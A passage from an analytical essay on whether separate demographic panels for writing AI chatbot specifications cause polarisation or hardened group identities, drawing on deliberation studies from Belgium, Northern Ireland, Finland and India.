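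Caution might have that advantage in a discussion about chatbots. A member can always describe a child whom a permissive rule could harm, while the benefits of an unrestricted answer are often harder to picture. If so, every panel might move towards stricter rules, whatever its members thought at the start. This is a guess, but organisers could check it by comparing opinions before and after discussion in panels that began on opposite sides.

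Differences in topic can't fully explain why the results differ. Affirmative action and civil unions are sensitive subjects too, yet the conservative groups in Colorado became more conservative. The experiment on Swedish also got different results on a single topic by changing only how people discussed it.

The studies disagree partly because they measured change differently. Li and colleagues measured distance from neutral, so moving from 4 to 5 on the seven-point scale counts as becoming more extreme, but swinging from 2 to 6 counts as no change. Their one-sided groups could include neutral members, so some of the rise may come from those people making up their minds. The Colorado and Finnish researchers tracked movement for or against a policy, and only the Finnish researchers had a control group. The Finnish supporters hardly moved from their starting positions, but compared with the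 control group they shifted much as the Colorado results would suggest. Only the Finnish opponents did not fit that pattern.

### When the panel shares a trait instead of an opinion

Members of the like-minded groups in these experiments began on the same side of the question, but people who share a demographic trait may disagree, as the AI raters did. In the survey for the experiment on Swedish, about 73% of Finnish speakers wanted Swedish lessons to be voluntary, but 60% also agreed that Swedish is an essential part of Finnish society. A panel of Finnish speakers chosen at random would usually have had plenty to disagree about, so the researchers had to sort people by opinion to get like-minded groups.

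A demographic panel is less likely to produce one-sided discussions when it is more evenly split and its discussion groups are larger. The table gives the chance that everyone in a randomly drawn group is on the same side.

| Split of opinion on the panel | Groups of 3 | Groups of 6 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 28% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 80 to 20 | 52% | 26% | 7% |
| 95 to 5 | 86% | 74% | 54% |

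The rural residents in the earlier example rejected the candour rule by 80 to 20. If they met in groups of six, about a quarter of the groups would be unanimous, and another 39% would have only one dissenter, who might keep quiet. A joint panel that met in groups of six would have just as many one-sided discussions if the whole public were split 80 to 20 on a rule. Splitting a panel by trait therefore adds to the risk of one-sided discussion only on questions where opinions vary with the trait.

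Those may be the questions for which organisers wanted a separate panel. In the religious minority from the example for counting rules, 95% wanted the chatbot to take minority holidays into account. Discussion can hardly raise that figure, but it could lead members to ask for a stronger rule, such as having the chatbot refuse to plan an event on any minority holiday. The majority might reject that rule even if it would have accepted the original.

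Sometimes the stronger rule is the better one. Gronlund, Herne and Strandberg point out that polarisation isn't always a fault in a discussion, and that disempowered people may find it easier to express their needs among themselves. For example, former prisoners who each thought they had met one indiscreet therapist might learn from one another that therapists routinely report to parole officers. They would then have good reason to want a stricter privacy rule than any of them had wanted before the discussion. Organisers need to know members' reasons as well as their votes to tell whether members learned something like this or merely encouraged one another.

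The effect of polarisation on a specification depends on how organisers collect opinions. If members rate a rule from 1 to 7, someone who moves from 6 to 7 raises the average. If they only mark whether they accept the rule, that shift doesn't affect the count, which rises only when neutral or opposed members decide to accept it.

Separate discussion can also make two groups seem to agree more than they did. Suppose 80% of each group accepts a rule. Its group-aware consensus is 0.64, below the cut-off of about 0.723 used in Collective Constitutional AI, so the rule would fail. If each group then meets alone and some dissenters give in, raising acceptance to 88% in both, the score becomes 0.77 and the rule passes. Organisers might mistake the effect of pressure within each group for common ground between them. If the two groups lean in opposite directions, however, a rule would fail such a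 strict test even before they became more extreme.

Organisers can reduce the risk without giving up separate panels. They can survey each panel's members beforehand and spread the dissenters across its discussion groups, with at least two in each group if there are enough. A nearly unanimous panel won't have enough dissenters, but the moderator can bring a written list of the other panel's strongest arguments and ask members to answer them. Organisers could test whether this helps by giving the list to a randomly chosen half of the discussion groups and comparing members' private votes a few weeks later.

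## Whether group-based panels harden group identities

Sitting on a separate panel could change how people see their own group even if it doesn't change their views on any rule. After a day on a women's panel, a member might care more about being a woman, or become more convinced that women and men want different things from a chatbot. Both are examples of identity hardening, in which people identify more strongly with their group or come to see groups as more fixed and separate.

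The worry about separate panels combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that seating people as women or as rural residents makes that identity more salient, or quicker to come to mind, and perhaps stronger. The second is that speaking for a group rewards people who stress its differences from other groups. The third is that a specification written group by group fixes a simplified picture of each group in the model. For example, a women's panel might not change how its members see themselves, but the model might still learn from the resulting specification that all women want the same thing.

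### Whether sitting with your own group strengthens the identity

To test whether group-based panels harden group identities, researchers would ask people how important their group is to them before and after the discussion. They would compare members of separate panels with members of joint panels and with people who had no discussion. They would also ask again some weeks later, because a discussion can make an identity feel more important for only a short time.

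Group-based panels could plausibly harden even trivial group identities, and real groups start with much stronger ones. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel divided schoolboys into groups on pretexts such as which of two painters they preferred, and the boys then awarded more money to members of their own group.

*How Group Discussions Create Strong Attitudes and Strong Partisans* (Levendusky, Druckman and McLain, 2016) found that Americans who discussed politics only with fellow partisans came to identify more strongly with their party. Few studies of discussion measure the strength of people's identity, and this one is the most direct evidence that group-based panels harden group identities. The effect is probably smaller on a demographic AI panel, except on questions that concern the group itself. Political parties compete with each other, and a conversation about politics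 is largely about what the two parties stand for. A conversation about whether chatbots should cite sources gives women or rural residents much less reason to think about what they have in common.

Most other studies measure how people feel about the other group. Those feelings are related to identity but not the same, since someone can become prouder of being Flemish without liking French speakers any less.

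In *Does Inter-group Deliberation Foster Inter-group Appreciation?*, Caluwaerts and Reuchamps report two experiments from a time of high tension between Belgium's Dutch and French speakers. In 2010, 83 people met for half a day in nine groups to discuss the country's future. Three groups had only Dutch speakers, three only French speakers, and three were mixed, with simultaneous translation. Before and after, participants rated their feelings towards the other language group from 0 (negative) to 10 (positive). The average rose from 6.61 to 7.56. Ratings rose 0.82 points more in mixed groups than in single-language groups, with traits such as age and education held constant.

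Those two figures suggest that the single-language groups also warmed to the other side. If about a third of participants were in mixed groups, the average rise in the single-language groups was roughly

$$0.95 - \frac{0.82}{3} \approx 0.7$$

and the rise in the mixed groups was about 1.5. This is approximate, and without a control group nobody can say how much of the rise came from the discussion. But there is no sign that half a day among speakers of their own language turned people against the others.

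The advantage of the mixed groups is also uncertain. The 95% margin of error is nearly as large as the advantage, and the usual formula tends to make that margin too small when there are only nine groups.

The second experiment was much larger. The G1000 Citizens' Summit of 2011 seated 704 people at 49 single-language tables and 32 bilingual ones to discuss social security, the distribution of welfare and immigration. This time the average feeling barely moved, from 7.26 to 7.21, because about as many people became more negative (30.6%) as more positive (31.5%). Caluwaerts and Reuchamps write that the odds of becoming more negative were a little over half as high at mixed tables as at single-language ones, while the chance of becoming more positive was about the same. (Their regression table names the mixed tables as the baseline, which would reverse the finding, so either the label or the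 text is wrong.)

The Belgian results give little support for the idea that good discussion can replace contact with the other group. In the first experiment, Caluwaerts and Reuchamps scored 1,664 contributions for qualities such as respect and the reasons people gave, and these scores didn't predict whose feelings improved. With 83 participants, they could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, organisers who separate groups shouldn't assume that a skilled moderator will improve relations between them as much as a meeting would.

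### What contact on a joint panel can do

The best-known case of contact on a joint panel comes from Northern Ireland. *Deliberating across Deep Divides* (Luskin, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2014) studied a Deliberative Poll in the Omagh area, where Catholic and Protestant parents discussed the future of local schools. Organisers interviewed 568 randomly chosen parents, and 124 of them attended a day of small-group discussions and sessions with experts. The slides in ARK's *A Deliberative Poll on Education* (2018) give the following figures for how each community saw the other.

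| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catholics who saw Protestants as open to reason | 33% | 56% |
| Catholics who saw Protestants as trustworthy | 49% | 58% |
| Protestants who saw Catholics as open to reason | 37% | 46% |
| Protestants who saw Catholics as trustworthy | 47% | 62% |

All four figures rose, but some of the rises represent very few people. About a third of the participants, or roughly 41 people, were Protestants, so a 9-point rise among them means about four people. Liking changed less than trust. Among all participants, favourable views of Catholics rose from 54% to 59%, and of Protestants from 54% to 55%. People can apparently come to see their neighbours as reasonable without becoming much fonder of them, and seeing them as reasonable is probably more useful for writing a shared specification.

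The schools question may also have been easy. *How Can You Think That?* (2013), a paper on the same poll, notes that Catholics and Protestants didn't hold very different positions on the policies discussed, even on teaching their children together. Participants therefore heard members of the other community argue for views that they held themselves. Many questions about chatbots probably divide groups little too, since people in five countries gave similar answers in Zhang and colleagues' survey. Contact might have less effect on a question that does divide the groups. *What Happens When Mini-Publics Are Held in a Deeply Divided Place?* compares two later Northern Irish forums. People who discussed whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom rated their discussion more highly than people who discussed social policy, but reported changing their opinions less.

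In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and Diamond report that affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other party and its supporters, also fell substantially at America in One Room.

None of this shows that separate panels harden identities. Neither Omagh nor America in One Room had separate groups for comparison, and a joint panel can improve relations even if separate panels don't worsen them. The Finnish immigration experiment had both mixed and like-minded groups, and supporters of immigration in the like-minded groups showed no loss of empathy with immigrants. Van der Does and Mazepus (2024) add in *Does party identification matter for deliberation?* that most of this research comes from forums with elaborate rules and facilitators. An AI panel held as an unsupervised online chat may not get the same results.

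### Whether speaking for a group rewards difference

Political scientists have argued for decades over what guaranteed representation does to people who speak for a group. Arend Lijphart holds that a divided society is most stable when every major group has a secure share of power. In his model, called consociational democracy, all the major groups join the government. Each can veto decisions that threaten its vital interests, receives a proportional share of seats and public money, and runs some of its own affairs, such as schools. The leaders bargain with one another, and their followers need little contact with other groups.

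Donald Horowitz objects that, under these guarantees, a leader who needs votes from only one group has no reason to appeal to anyone else, and a rival can always accuse her of conceding too much. He would instead make politicians depend on votes from several groups. Nigeria's constitution of 1979, for example, required a winning presidential candidate to get at least a quarter of the vote in at least two-thirds of the states.

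Applied to AI panels, Lijphart's argument supports giving each group its own panel and having representatives negotiate at the end. Horowitz's supports rules that make a proposal's success depend on support from outside the proposer's group. Belgium has long been one of Lijphart's main examples, and its politicians limited contact between the language groups because they feared it would increase hostility. Caluwaerts and Reuchamps conclude from their experiments that such separation may do more harm than good.

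Indian village councils hold real power, and their quotas provide a test of whether group-based representation hardens group identities. A constitutional amendment requires the councils to reserve some positions for members of scheduled castes and tribes, the official name for groups that have historically faced discrimination. The reserved council presidencies rotate among villages, so in each election some villages have one and similar villages do not. Dunning and Nilekani (2013), in *Ethnic Quotas and Political Mobilization*, studied three states and compared villages that had a nearly equal chance of a reserved presidency.

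If guaranteed office mainly rewarded leaders for serving their own group, villagers from those castes and tribes should have received more when one of them was president. The comparison shows little sign of that. According to Kopas's summary in *Do Party Politics Undermine Ethnic Quotas?*, the share who said they had received a job or benefit from the council was only 1.6 percentage points higher in reserved villages, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage. Sharing the president's party seemed to matter more, and may have raised the chance of a job or benefit by as much as 30%.

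The researchers also read villagers a campaign speech by an invented candidate, varying the candidate's caste and party at random. Villagers were more likely to support a candidate from their own party than one from their own caste. Dunning and Nilekani suggest that parties with members from several castes weaken the link between a politician's caste and whom she helps.

The results don't strongly support either theorist. The reserved presidencies didn't produce the caste favouritism one would expect from Horowitz's argument, but they also brought disadvantaged villagers little of the material benefit that supporters of quotas hoped for. The case is also an imperfect test of the two views, because India reserves the office but lets villagers of every caste take part in choosing who fills it, directly or through their council members. The winner therefore usually needs support from outside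 her own group. The closest equivalent for AI is a joint panel with quotas. A separate panel is more like a separate electorate, in which only members of a group vote for its representatives.

Reserved office can also affect how other people treat the group. Chauchard (2014), in *Can Descriptive Representation Change Beliefs about a Stigmatized Group?*, used the same rotation of seats in rural India and had villagers answer questions privately through an MP3 player. Members of dominant castes in reserved villages still held low opinions of the scheduled castes, but they were less inclined to discriminate, apparently because they had come to see discrimination as less acceptable socially and legally. This is evidence against the fear that guaranteed representation provokes a backlash. Because it concerns people outside the group, it doesn't show whether the scheduled castes' own identity became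 stronger.

Much of Horowitz's mechanism doesn't apply to AI panels chosen by lottery, because their members don't stand for re-election as Indian politicians do. But some rewards for stressing differences remain. A community organisation that recruits panel members may want to show that it won something distinctive for its community. Under the Danish proposal, a group gets its own wording printed only if it still disagrees with the majority after discussion, which gives it a reason not to compromise.

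The counting rule can also reward difference. Suppose members of group B, the invented religious minority, are choosing between two rules about holidays. Under the strict rule, the chatbot refuses to plan an event on a minority holiday. Under the notice rule, it points out any religious holiday on the chosen date and lets the user decide.

| | Strict rule | Notice rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in group B | 90% | 85% |
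| Agreement in group A | 30% | 80% |
| Product of the groups' shares | 0.27 | 0.68 |

A member who wants to win the vote on group B's own panel should propose the strict rule. If the organisers instead score proposals by group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the share of each group that agrees, she does much better with the notice rule. This score gives people a reason to seek wider support, as Horowitz wanted. It also gives each group something close to Lijphart's veto, because low agreement in one group can defeat a proposal. The score can affect what people propose only if they know about it beforehand.

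Organisers could run a direct test by telling a random half of a panel's members that only their own group will vote on their proposals, and telling the other half that every group will. Researchers who don't know which half wrote each proposal could then rate how much it stresses the group's differences from other groups. On an AI panel this would take almost no extra work, because the organisers would change only one sentence of the instructions.

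### Whether the model learns a simplified picture

A specification can exaggerate group differences even if the panel's members don't. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men want a chatbot to give its own opinion on moral questions. Organisers run separate panels for women and men, and adopt the majority view from each. The resulting specification requires the chatbot to give its opinion to women but not to men, which turns a difference of 20 percentage points in what people want into a difference of 100 points in how the chatbot behaves.

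A developer who checked only user satisfaction might not notice that the group-by-group rules describe both women and men poorly. With equal numbers of women and men, these rules give 60% of users what they want, while a single rule for everyone would give it to 50%. The group-by-group rules therefore look like an improvement, even though they are wrong for 40% of users.

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, use the word "reification" to describe a model reducing complex identities to rigid stereotypes. They also stress that cultures aren't fixed, because members continually argue over what their culture is. This counts against treating one consultation as a group's settled position, but not against consulting groups, since Peter and Devlin want communities to have more power over how developers train models.

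Organisers also shouldn't treat a panellist as a stable representative of her group. The women in Ali and colleagues' study disagreed widely about the same answers. A panellist may change her mind during the discussion, and she belongs to other groups that may matter more to her on a given question. STELA kept a rule even if it was based on only one person's objection. That is a sensible way to collect concerns, but a developer who then writes "Latino users object to this" presents what may be one person's remark as the view of millions of people. A record such as "two of nine participants objected in 2023" is much harder to misread.

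The best measurements of this kind of simplification come from ordinary models, not models trained on group-by-group specifications. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) studied nine ethnic communities who live on both sides of China's border with mainland Southeast Asia. It uses the term "identity ossification" for answers that reduce a cross-border identity to a single national one, for example by presenting the Dai purely as a Chinese minority although closely related people live in Thailand.

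For each community, the researchers asked models eleven open questions in English and in Chinese. They also asked yes-or-no questions about the same facts, such as whether two communities share an origin. An AI judge scored how far each open answer recognised the cross-border identity, and people who knew each community scored a sample to check the judge. Ossification appeared in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English answers and 62.6% of DeepSeek-V3.2's Chinese answers. The models often gave a single-nation account even when they answered the matching factual question correctly.

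Sun and colleagues suggest that official categories may be part of the cause. In the 1950s, China began sorting its population into what became 56 recognised ethnic groups, and much of the later writing by officials and scholars uses those categories. A model trained on these texts may learn to describe people with the same categories. A specification built from separate panels could have a similar effect on a smaller scale, because its categories would be whichever ones the organisers used for recruitment. STELA's "Southeast Asian" group, for example, covers people with several languages and religions.

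That is still an extrapolation. A few pages of rules are tiny compared with a model's training data, and a specification could even reduce stereotyping, as STELA's own rules against it were meant to do. To test this, a developer could write two specifications from the same set of panel answers, one organised by group and one by subject, and train a copy of the same model on each. The developer would then ask both copies open questions about the groups and compare the range of views they describe with the range the panel members expressed. Asking a model whether women disagree about a rule wouldn't be enough, because the results from the Chinese border suggest that it may correctly answer yes and then write as though they all agreed.

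### Ways to reduce the risk

Organisers can recruit on several traits at once, so that members of a group differ in other ways and have traits in common with members of other groups. The Indian results give this approach some support, because party ties that cut across caste seem to have weakened the effect of caste. A project at the DCU Conflict Institute in Dublin similarly recruited only women for discussions across the Irish border, expecting them to share everyday experiences and problems even if they disagreed about politics. The project's description doesn't include a measured effect on identity.

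Recruiting this way can make a panel less typical of its group. If 80% of rural residents support one party and the organisers give each party half of the 30 rural seats, they have to weight the answers to restore the true balance. By Kish's formula, the 30 members then provide about as much information on rural opinion as 22 equally weighted ones. That modest loss is worth accepting if the extra variety stops people from equating rural residents with the larger party, but organisers with only ten seats might not accept it.

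Another option is to avoid the familiar labels. *Lessons Learned* describes an exercise in Northern Ireland that grouped people by their values instead of as Catholics and Protestants. Participants and facilitators found this refreshing and said it moved conversations away from "them and us". Some groups also invented a fictional person to represent each segment, which helped them discuss other people's values but could easily create new stereotypes. People can also become attached to a new label almost as soon as they receive it, as in Tajfel's experiments. Organisers who sort people by opinion, as Polis does, might therefore do better not to tell participants which group they are in.

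The evidence for contact between groups is stronger than for either of these. A two-stage design, in which groups meet separately and then together, could keep the benefits of separate discussion and add contact. The Belgian and Northern Irish studies don't show whether an hour together would undo any hardening from a day apart, because neither used that order. Organisers who can hold only one joint session might choose a topic on which opinion doesn't follow group lines, as in Omagh, and leave the divisive rules for later.

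The specification itself can mention groups less often, because many rules that come from a group's experience don't need to name the group. For example, the former prisoners' rule about consulting a lawyer before contact with a parole officer can apply to anyone on parole. This is safer than having the model infer who is a former prisoner and apply special values to them. It doesn't work for every rule, since African American participants in STELA asked for something specific about skin colour.

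Developers can also keep indecision and disagreement in the data. For *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) worked with 30 community organisations in Montréal to collect judgements of images of public spaces, and fine-tuned an image generator on those judgements. Residents then compared the new model's images with the original's. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the new model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. A developer who left out the neutral judgements could say that residents preferred the new model by 70% to 30%, although more than half of the judgements favoured neither. Mushkani would treat the neutral answers as a sign that the values are still unsettled, and a specification could likewise mark a rule as undecided instead of assigning each group a view.

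### Measuring identity on an AI panel

STELA, CALMA, Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's survey recorded what people wanted from a chatbot. None reported how strongly participants identified with their groups before and after taking part, so they provide no direct evidence on whether AI panels harden group identities. Evidence for either view has to come from studies of political parties, languages, religions and castes.

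Identity is fairly easy to measure. In *Debating Europe, transforming identities*, Di Mauro and Fiket examined whether two days of deliberation among 348 Europeans changed how European they felt. An AI panel could include two or three similar questions about gender, ethnicity or region, and one about how much members of the group have in common. The last question matters because someone may feel no more rural after the panel than before, but still come to believe that all rural people think alike.

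Organisers have to ask panellists about their group identity before the discussion, because people remember their earlier views badly. *Partisan underestimation of the polarizing influence of group discussion* (2016) reports two experiments in which groups of four to six like-minded people became more extreme, then remembered their earlier attitudes as more extreme than they had been. If panellists made the same error about identity, asking them only afterwards would miss some of the hardening. But questions about identity can make people more aware of it, so organisers should ask them a week or two ahead, among unrelated questions, and put the same questions to a control group.

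A useful test would need more people than most separate panels have had. Suppose individual changes on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2, and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 points between separate and joint panels, about the size of the Belgian effect. If everyone's answers were independent, each kind of panel would need

$$\frac{2 \times (1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2^2}{0.8^2} \approx 98$$

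people. Members of a discussion group influence one another, which raises the number to about 130 if they meet in groups of eight and 5% of the variation lies between groups. With a control group of the same size, the total is about 400 people. That is nine times as many as took part in STELA but fewer than half as many as Anthropic recruited for its joint panel in 2023.
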